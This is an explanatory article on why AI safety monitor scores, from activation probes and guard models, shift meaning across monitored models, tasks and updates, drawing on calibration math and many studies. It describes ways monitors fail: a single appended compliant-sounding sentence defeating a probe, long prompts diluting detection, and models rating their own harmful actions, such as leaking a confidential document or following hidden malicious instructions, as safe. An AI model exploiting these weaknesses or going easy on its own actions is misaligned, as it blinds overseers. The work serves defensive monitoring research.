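# Making safety monitor scores mean the same thing across different AI models

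## What a monitor score is and what it could mean

A safety monitor assigns a risk score to an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. AI companies run monitors alongside their deployed models to catch, for instance, a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) that has started to obey instructions an attacker hid in a web page. The score is one number, often between 0 and 1, and the people who act on it tend to treat 0.9 as alarming and 0.2 as not, whichever model is being monitored. But a score has no unit of its own, so when the monitored model changes, the same 0.9 can correspond to a different rate of false alarms or a different chance that something harmful is going on. This can happen even if the monitor still separates harmful cases from harmless ones equally well.

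### Monitors that read text and monitors that read activations

A guard model is a language model that monitors another model by reading its input and output text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters that reads the activations of Beam-501B-A23B, a large language model from Reflection AI.

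Probes take less computation than guard models, which run a second language model over the conversation. A probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed, so it can score every token as it appears. Probes have often been less accurate than guard models, but not always. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces (records of agent sessions), the probe of Alfano and colleagues caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a guard model built on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

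At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write out the rule by which a probe reaches a decision. The probe turns the activations X into a number f(X), adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ. It then compares the result with a threshold τ:

alarm if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The guard models in their comparison have no such rule, because the researchers prompt a language model for a verdict. A guard model can still produce a score. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used the probability that their guard model gave to the answer "true" when it judged whether an agent's latest action served a goal the user never set.

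### From a score to an alarm

The monitor raises an alarm when a case scores at or above the threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that do. Together, these two rates are the operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both, so an operator who wants to miss fewer harmful cases must accept more false alarms.

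Operators usually start by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the thresholds of their text classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their finished system, which combines a text classifier with a probe, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because some of the flagged conversations may really be harmful, but the two rates are nearly equal when harm is rare.

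A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per task, because the same monitor can have very different rates under each. Suppose a monitor checks an agent ten times during one harmless task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

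How many alarms turn out to be real depends on a further quantity, the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful:

share of alarms that are real = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the records of agents' tool calls. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of one detector's alarms were real. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved that share between 3.9% and 11.7%. So even the false-positive rate depends on both the monitor and the particular population of harmless cases.

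Nobody has a firm figure for the base rate in most deployments. Abbasi and colleagues ran their tests at rates from 1% to 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses 8%. That figure is for malicious user queries, and the paper acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave.

### Ranking and scale

Researchers most often summarize a monitor with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with half credit for ties:

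AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The formula contains no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score or doubling every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. However, a threshold that isn't adjusted to match will then fall at a different point in the distribution.

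The detector with 12 false alarms for every true one had an AUROC of 0.879, which looks respectable. Gao reports a starker case, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 that monitored an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B as it faced planted instructions in the benchmark AgentDojo. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one of ten attempts. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed 40 such cases and so treats the result as insufficiently supported, but catching none of 38 is still much worse than an AUROC of 0.922 suggests.

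Two monitors can have the same AUROC and false-positive rate (FPR) but catch different shares of harmful cases. Suppose one monitor's harmless and harmful scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 2.5. Its AUROC is 0.96, and a threshold with a 1% FPR catches 57% of harmful cases. A second monitor has the same harmless scores, but its harmful scores have a mean of 3.95 and a standard deviation of 2. Its AUROC is also 0.96, but it catches 79% of harmful cases at a 1% FPR. *False Floors* (2026) shows the effect in safety routing, where a score decides how a system handles each request. At a fixed AUROC of 0.80, the same router did better or worse than its baseline depending on the relative spread of the two classes' scores.

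*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on matched pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and notes that a probe may order most pairs correctly even though the harmful and harmless scores overlap too much for any common threshold to work. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 0.3 and 0.2 in one pair and 0.8 and 0.7 in another, the probe orders both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to flag the harmful request at 0.3 also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

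### One threshold, two models

In this example, an operator uses one monitor on two AI models whose scores differ only in scale. For model A, harmless and harmful cases each have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0 for harmless cases and 2.5 for harmful ones. For model B, every score is 0.5 plus 1.2 times what it would have been for A, so harmless scores have mean 0.5, harmful scores have mean 3.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1.2.

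The operator sets the threshold for model A at 2.326, which 1% of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and then uses the same threshold for model B. On B's scale, 2.326 is only (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so 6.4% of harmless cases reach it. Suppose that for both models, one case in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
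| FPR at threshold 2.326 | 1% | 6.4% |
| TPR at threshold 2.326 | 57% | 84% |
| True alarms per 100,000 cases | 57 | 84 |
| False alarms per 100,000 cases | about 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5.4% | 1.3% |

The monitor separates harmful from harmless cases equally well in both models, but B produces six times as many alarms, nearly all of them false. Someone who looked only at detections might conclude that the monitor works better on B. Both differences come from using the same threshold for both models. Raising B's threshold to 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.326 = 3.29 gives it exactly the same operating point as A.

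Computing the AUROC over the cases of all models together, rather than for each model separately, counts a mismatch in scale against the monitor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws this distinction for conversations. Averaging the AUROCs computed within each conversation corresponds to a monitor that may use a different threshold for every conversation. A deployed monitor has one threshold for all of them, so the pooled AUROC is the relevant figure. The same principle applies to models, but the pooled AUROC is not very sensitive to the mismatch. When equal numbers of cases from A and B are mixed, it falls only from 0.96 to 0.95, although the false-positive rates at the shared threshold differ by a factor of six. Detecting the problem requires measuring the monitor's performance at that threshold separately for each model.

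### Three things "the same score" could mean

Someone who asks for scores that mean the same thing across models might want any of three properties.

The most modest meaning that scores could share across models is a false-alarm rate. For every model, 1% of harmless cases would then score 2.326 or higher. An operator can check this without any examples of harm, because it depends only on harmless cases. The operator can also predict how many harmless cases reviewers will have to read.

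A stronger property is the same strength of evidence. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable a score is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. For model A the likelihood ratio of a score s works out as exp(2.5s − 3.125), so a score of exactly 2.326 is 14.7 times more probable for a harmful case than for a harmless one. For model B the same score has a likelihood ratio of 2.0, which is weak evidence of anything. (The figure for a case about which one knows only that it raised an alarm is different: TPR divided by FPR, 57 for A and 13 for B.)

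The property that most people probably have in mind is the same probability of harm. Among all cases that score 2.326, a certain share are harmful, and one would like that share to be equal for every model. Bayes' rule connects it to the likelihood ratio:

odds of harm given the score = likelihood ratio × odds of harm before the score

If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 2.326 raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1.5% for model A and to 0.2% for model B.

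The word "calibrated" is used for more than one of these meanings. Alfano and colleagues call their probe calibrated when its threshold limits false alarms to at most 5% of harmless traces. In OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), calibrated scores "more accurately represent the probability" that a piece of content breaks the rules. It is easy to read any score between 0 and 1 as a probability, even when nothing supports that reading. Alfano and colleagues, for example, gave harmful and harmless passages equal weight in training. A classifier that learned perfectly from data weighted this way would output the probability of harm in a world where half of all passages are harmful. Its score of 0.9 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 9, so in a deployment with one harmful case in 1,000, the actual probability of harm would be about 0.9%.

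### Why a score seldom keeps all three

Between models A and B, all three properties fail, but subtracting 0.5 from B's scores and then dividing by 1.2 restores all three. This works because B differs from A only in scale. Two further models, C and D, illustrate differences beyond scale.

Model C has the same score distributions as A for both harmful and harmless cases, but its users misuse it more often, and one case in 100 is harmful. Model D has the same rate of harmful cases as A and the same scores for harmless ones, but the monitor is less accurate. Harmful cases have a mean score of 1 instead of 2.5, and the AUROC is 0.76.

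| A score of 2.326 | FPR at that score | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 14.7 | 1.5% |
| Model B | 6.4% | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| Model C (higher base rate) | 1% | 14.7 | 13% |
| Model D (less accurate monitor) | 1% | 6.2 | 0.6% |

At a score of 2.326, model C has the same false-alarm rate and likelihood ratio as A, but its probability of harm is nine times as high. The operator could relabel C's scores so that 2.326 again corresponded to a 1.5% probability. But then 8% of C's harmless cases would reach that score, compared with 1% of A's, and the score's likelihood ratio would drop to 1.5. If two models have different prior odds of harm, Bayes' rule implies that a score with the same likelihood ratio for both must correspond to different probabilities of harm.

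Model D's scores match model A's in false-alarm rate but not in strength of evidence. Relabelling D's scores as likelihood ratios would make the evidence match, and because D and A have the same base rate, the probabilities would match too. However, the false-alarm rates would no longer match. Only 0.07% of D's harmless cases and 1.4% of its harmful ones reach a likelihood ratio of 14.7. An operator who applied this threshold to both models would see almost no alarms from D, because a weak monitor rarely produces strong evidence.

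The general result comes from a dispute about fairness in criminal justice. COMPAS is a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and critics objected that its false-positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white ones. Its defenders replied that a "high risk" label was equally likely to be right in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could hardly have been satisfied at once. Rearranging the formula for the share of alarms that are real gives

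FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

where p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of alarms that are real. In her data 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At equal PPV and equal TPR, then, the false-positive rate for black defendants has to be about 1.6 times as high.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups with different base rates share a threshold of 0.50. The percentages of alarms that are real are fairly similar, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, about the same as the first group's, but the two groups then have different thresholds.

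Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no threshold. They considered a score that gives the correct probability within each group, has the same average for harmless cases in both groups, and has the same average for harmful cases in both groups. Such a score exists only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. A score can approximately meet all three requirements only if one of these conditions approximately holds. The theorem also applies when the two groups are cases from two monitored models rather than groups of people.

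Equal base rates alone do not ensure that a useful score can keep all three meanings. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the demands can be met when base rates are equal, but their example score gives every case the same number, which makes it useless as a monitor. Models A and D have equal base rates and still cannot share all three meanings. In practice, a score keeps all three only where harm is equally common in both models and the monitor is equally accurate on both, with distributions of the same shape. An operator with many models has to decide which meaning to hold fixed, based on what the alarms are for.

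### Another model, another task, another version

Three kinds of change can alter what a score means, and they often occur together. The most obvious is using the monitor on another model. Models differ in how they write and in their activations, and an evaluation can easily end up relying on one model unintentionally. In the AgentDojo recordings that Abbasi and colleagues used, GPT-4o alone accounts for 81.3% of the sessions in which an attack succeeded, so a threshold chosen on such data is largely a threshold for GPT-4o.

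A score's meaning can also change when the same monitored model does a different task. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold for one classifier of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a change of inputs can make a fixed threshold unreliable even when the ranking remains accurate. The surrounding conversation can matter too. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), language models that check reasoning for errors became more lenient after an earlier round of audit and repair, with no detectable gain in their ability to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

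Finally, a new version may replace the old one. Updating the monitored model can be enough to change a monitor's error rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, while no AUROC in their main comparison changed by more than 0.0058.

A monitor's scores can also change when the monitor is updated. Researchers have long measured the toxicity of language models with Perspective API, a commercial scoring service. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, GPT-3's toxicity on one benchmark fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when researchers repeated the scoring later. The drop came from a change in the service rather than an improvement in GPT-3. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the scores of its new moderation model would be "significantly more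 consistent" across future models. However, its current guide, *Moderation*, describes the scores as the model's confidence and warns developers that policies built on them "may need recalibration over time" because the company keeps upgrading the underlying model.

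## How the task and the author of a text shift the scores

Models A and B are invented. To measure how much real scores shift, researchers keep the monitor fixed and change what it reads. They can change the task (including the subject, the length of the text and the kind of user) or the author (the model that wrote the text). Most measurements so far vary the task. The few that vary the author tend to change something else at the same time.

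### Subject matter and kind of user

A guard model's false-positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts it is tested on. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran the open guard model WildGuard at its normal threshold on three sets of harmless prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions, 1.2% of the safe prompts in the benchmark XSTest, and 75.1% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, which look harmful but are not.

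OR-Bench is an extreme case, but prompts from ordinary users can also push false alarms well above the rate a threshold was set to allow. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal computations to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. For each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% of them with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

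A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but chance would rarely take the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also came closer to the target. Part of the cause is that MTK compares each prompt with stored examples, some from Dolly, so Dolly prompts score unusually low. But a much simpler detector with no stored examples, which only measures how unexpected the text is to a language model, flagged 12% to 17% of the same prompts, so there must be another cause.

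Equalizing the models' false-positive rates on one kind of traffic did not keep them equal on another. Each of the four models had its own threshold, set to give the same nominal false-positive rate on Dolly, but their rates on ToxicChat differed by more than a factor of two.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered detection, because the earlier thresholds had been too low for real traffic. On Llama-2, a linear probe caught an average of 95.4% of attacks across twelve attack types with the Dolly threshold, but 70.5% with the ToxicChat threshold. On Vicuna, its detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3%.

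Small errors in a threshold can have large effects when many attacks score almost the same. In one family of attacks on Llama-2, the prompts contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. MTK caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

### A ranking that carries over and a threshold that does not

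The audit by Sadhu and colleagues separates the two parts of a monitor's performance most clearly. It concerns detectors of compliance, which have to judge whether a scenario breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The researchers built a very simple activation probe for the purpose. They took the monitored model's activations at the last token of each text, averaged them over compliant cases (c) and over violating cases (v), and scored new cases along the line between the two averages:

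score(x) = a(x) · (v − c) / ‖v − c‖

Here a(x) is the activation for text x. The paper uses the opposite sign, so that high scores indicate compliance. The researchers fitted this direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains, including European data protection law, American health privacy law and Reddit's content policy, and then tested each pair in the other 19.

The scores ranked examples almost as well across domains as within them. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and none of the 380 combinations fell below 0.79. But a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate in one domain gave a median false-positive rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of combinations. Probabilities derived from the scores were also less reliable across domains, with an average gap between stated and observed probability of 15.6 percentage points,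 compared with 2.3 within a domain.

Some of the spread is noise. The smallest domain had only 16 compliant cases in its test set, so one extra false alarm raises its false alarm rate by about six percentage points. But 15 of the 20 domains had 100 such cases, so noise is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 5% to over 26%.

Another result from the audit suggests why the ranking transfers so well. Deleting the rule from the text barely changed the AUROC (0.955 instead of 0.952), and replacing it with a rule from another domain also made little difference. The probe therefore seems to detect whether a scenario sounds like wrongdoing in general, which works about equally well in every domain. But if harmless scenarios in finance sound a little more like wrongdoing than harmless scenarios in education, a threshold set in one domain can be wrong for the other, even if the ranking within each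 stays the same.

The same audit tested existing guard models, which were trained to recognise unsafe content, on these compliance cases. At their normal thresholds, the models caught only about 6% to 21% of violations. The researchers then chose new thresholds using labelled compliance cases. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of violations caught.

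| Monitor | AUROC | F1 at original threshold | F1 after ten labelled pairs | F1 after full calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| General-purpose model as judge (8B) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |

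Qwen3Guard's improvement is real, because it could already rank violations above compliant cases and its original threshold hid this almost completely. The improvements lower in the table are less impressive than they look. Half of the test cases are violations, so a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, and neither the HarmBench classifier nor Llama Guard 3 reaches that even with the full calibration set. The judge got worse, which shows that a threshold set with ten pairs can be poorer than the one it replaces.

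Task difficulty also matters. *SCOPE* (2026) tested language models that judge which of two answers is better, using a threshold meant to keep their error rate to at most 10%. When the threshold was set on an easy benchmark, the error rate on a harder one reached 20%. A threshold set on the harder benchmark was too cautious for the easy one, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%.

### Short and long prompts

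Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show how much prompt length alone can shift scores. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these probes on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which combined an ordinary or harmful request with the contents of several code repositories.

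The effect of length depended on how a probe combined the scores of individual tokens. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so the other tokens dominate the average unless the weights single out the request almost perfectly. A probe that took a plain average missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

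Taking the highest token score instead avoids missing attacks in long prompts but flags more harmless ones. One such probe missed none of the long attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. A long prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high, just as repeated checks of an agent do. If 1% of harmless 5,000-token prompts contained a passage above the threshold, and the parts of a long prompt were independent, 84% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would contain one.

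The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. Its false-positive rate was 0.7% on short prompts and 1.2% on long ones, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The change of architecture removed most of the shift between short and long prompts, which developers might otherwise have tried to correct by setting a separate threshold for each length.

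All of these probes read the user's prompt, not the model's reply, so the results concern a new kind of task and not a new author. The results also include error rates at only one threshold, without separate AUROCs for short and long prompts. When a probe misses 87.9% of long attacks but flags none of the harmless long prompts, we can't tell from the error rates alone whether a lower threshold would catch many of the attacks or whether the harmful and harmless prompts have become hard to tell apart.

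### When moving the threshold does not help

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a different kind of monitor in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, two models that take images as well as text. The probes were meant to recognise requests whose safety depends on the image, such as a question about how to serve a dish when the photograph shows spoiled food. They trained each probe on one of two benchmarks, VSCBench or MSSBench, and tested it on the other, using four layers of each model.

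At first the failure looked like a misplaced threshold. Probes trained on MSSBench with a threshold for 5% false positives flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% of harmless cases in VSCBench. In the other direction the rate was between 1.7% and 13.6%. When the researchers reset each threshold using harmless cases from the new benchmark, the false-positive rates returned to between 4.2% and 5.1%. (They used the same cases to set and to check the threshold, so this much was nearly guaranteed.)

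The probes were still almost useless. Their AUROCs on the new benchmark were between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark. With the corrected thresholds, they caught 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful cases, averaged over the four layers, while random guessing at the same false-positive rate would catch 5%. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct labels, raised this only to 6.9% to 14.8%. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate would have thought the correction had worked.

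Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the benchmarks. In each one, images alone predict the labels fairly well, so a probe can learn features of one collection of images that have little to do with the hazards in another. Transfer was also poor in the compliance audit, where directions fitted on compliance data had an average AUROC of 0.55 on benchmarks of unsafe content, and directions fitted on unsafe content averaged 0.48 on compliance data. Among related tasks, then, the main problem was the threshold, but across more distant tasks the ranking failed too, and adjusting the scores cannot fix that.

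### Replies from different models

A model's writing style can change a score even when the content stays the same. When Sadhu and colleagues added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of each case, their activation probe stopped flagging 72.4% of the violations it had caught. Paraphrasing the text or adding a misleading sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. The probe reads the last token, so it is sensitive to how a text ends. A model that habitually ends with reassurances might therefore get lower scores, but the researchers added these sentences themselves and did not compare texts by different authors.

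*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, did compare authors. It tested nine guard models on 12 datasets of prompts and replies, including ToxicChat, XSTest and BeaverTails. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard, two of Aegis-Guard, two HarmBench classifiers, MD-Judge and WildGuard. Each guard outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers converted the model's internal scores for the two words into a probability.

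Calibration here means that stated probabilities match how often the guard is right. Liu and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted a guard's N verdicts into bins by confidence, compared average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

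The guards were badly overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, gave most verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence but were wrong more often than that implies. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging replies (MD-Judge), and the highest was close to 28% for both. A guard could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

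Liu and colleagues then divided the replies to jailbreak attacks by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on those from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala. They suggest that guards trained on replies from a single model generalise poorly to others, and note that the Llama Guard models were trained on replies from Llama.

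That explanation may be right, but the data don't separate it from others. The researchers split an existing collection by author and do not show that the ten models answered the same prompts or produced harmful replies equally often. For seven of the nine guards, calibration error was lowest on Qwen's replies, which suggests that those replies were easier to judge. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on replies from Llama 2. This would be expected if the attacks rarely worked on Llama 2, because F1 tends to fall when harmful cases are rare, even if the guard is unchanged. Calibration error also has no direction, so an operator can't use it to tell whether one model's replies would cause more false alarms than another's.

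Liu and colleagues tried to correct the guards' calibration without retraining them. They used temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a guard's probabilities by one fitted amount. They fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. The average error on replies fell modestly for eight of the nine guards, including Llama Guard (from 22.7% to 19.4%), but rose for MD-Judge (from 11.4% to 14.5%). Because a single temperature preserves the order of the scores, it cannot bring the scores for two authors' texts into line.

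Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The researchers gave each guard a single space as an input with no content, then divided its later probabilities by the ones it gave the space, to remove any built-in leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe". On prompts, this helped five of six guards, in most cases by three points or less, but raised WildGuard's average error from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies, it made seven of nine guards worse, and MD-Judge's average error rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

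*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails that score an AI agent's replies by text similarity. The calibrated guardrail raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol, which makes a true false-alarm rate above about 1.6% unlikely for either model. On new harmless tasks, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The change of task thus raised the false-alarm rate far more for Sol than for Luna, which a test on Luna alone would have missed. Raising the threshold had also reduced the number of cases the guardrail caught in Luna's replies from 11 to 1, out of 19 it should have caught.

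This is closer to what an operator needs than the 2024 comparison because it gives a false-alarm rate for each author, but it covers only two models and one type of guardrail. The most informative experiment would have many models answer the same harmless prompts and compare how often a guard with a fixed threshold flags each model's answers. There is still little evidence of that kind, much less than there is on changes of task.

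### The prompt around the text

A guard model's score for a text also depends on the instructions and conversation around it. Liu and colleagues asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge replies that consisted of a single space, which should be safe whatever the user asked. The original Llama Guard gave these replies an average probability of being safe of 62% after harmless requests and 29% after harmful ones. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 63% and 16%. Two models that give identical replies could therefore get different scores because their users ask for different things.

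How well a guard performs can depend heavily on where the operator puts the text in its prompt. Guards usually have one place for the user's message and another for the model's reply. In the compliance audit, WildGuard's AUROC on financial cases was 0.512, close to guessing, when the researchers entered the cases as user messages, and 0.874 when they entered the same cases as replies. All four guards they tested this way did better on the main compliance dataset when judging cases as replies, though the gain was small for some.

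### Monitors that score their own work

A text's position in the conversation also indicates to a language model who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. Each action appeared either in the user's message in a new conversation or where it would be if the monitor had just produced it. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were then five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action.

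Telling a monitor that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings under different statements about who wrote the code were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings depended on the structure of the conversation, and above all on whether the monitor had actually produced the action.

Besides raising scores, this bias makes correct and incorrect code harder to separate, because the monitors raised their ratings of incorrect code more. On programming tasks where automatic tests checked the solutions, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the monitor rated its own work in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so within the same reply. With code from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that implied the monitor had written it. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other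 sources could therefore set a threshold that fails when the monitor reviews its own actions.

It is less clear whether monitors are also lenient towards other models from their own family. When Khullar and colleagues compared pairs of models, the effect was concentrated where author and monitor were the same model, which is some evidence against a strong leniency towards the whole family. But they also cite Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), who found that language models acting as judges favour the outputs of models from their own family. That study looked at ratings of quality and did not measure how many harmful actions a safety monitor would miss.

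Operators can largely avoid self-attribution bias by copying the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a score, but a preference for familiar text could remain because it depends on the text itself. Khullar and colleagues describe other research that traces this preference to perplexity: models give higher ratings to text they find more predictable, and their own output is predictable to them in any conversation.

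## What a model update does to a monitor that reads activations

An activation probe may score the same conversation differently after a model update, because it reads the monitored model's internal state, which can change with each new version. A guard model's score does not depend on which model produced the conversation. Several studies from 2026 measured the resulting damage to probes. Separating damage to the ranking from damage to the threshold resolves the apparent conflict between their results.

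### Why a probe belongs to one version of a model

Nearly all of these studies use linear probes. A linear probe takes the monitored model's activations h(x) for a prompt x at one layer, which is a list of several thousand numbers. It standardizes each number by subtracting a stored mean m and dividing by a stored standard deviation s. Finally, it multiplies each result by a fixed weight, adds them up, and adds a constant b:

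score(x) = w · [(h(x) − m) / s] + b

Everything in this formula except h(x) comes from the model version the developer trained the probe on. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the prompt's activations lie.

Suppose an update moves the activations for a prompt by d(x). The score then changes by w · [d(x) / s], so movement at right angles to w has no effect. If all prompts move equally far along w, every score changes by the same amount. If they also spread out along w, the scale of the scores changes too, as it did for model B. Either change puts the threshold in the wrong place without affecting the AUROC.

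An update can move activations a long way while hardly changing the scores. Shire and Kim fine-tuned copies of the base model Mistral-7B on different datasets and measured how far the average activation of harmless prompts moved, in units of one standard deviation of a single feature. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, it had moved 29 units, but only about 0.04 units along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, it had moved 51 units, with about 2.1 along the probe's direction. At the worst-affected layer, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts then flagged about 21%, compared with 1.6% after the Alpaca training.

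Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. They trained only one model on each dataset and don't claim to have shown the cause. If they are right, an update meant to make a model safer is especially likely to disturb its safety monitor. The errors were largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400.

An update can also rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, while the probe keeps using the old direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to a chat version of its base model and to a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The separating direction had rotated by 17° to 35°,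 but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed little, by −0.011 to +0.027.

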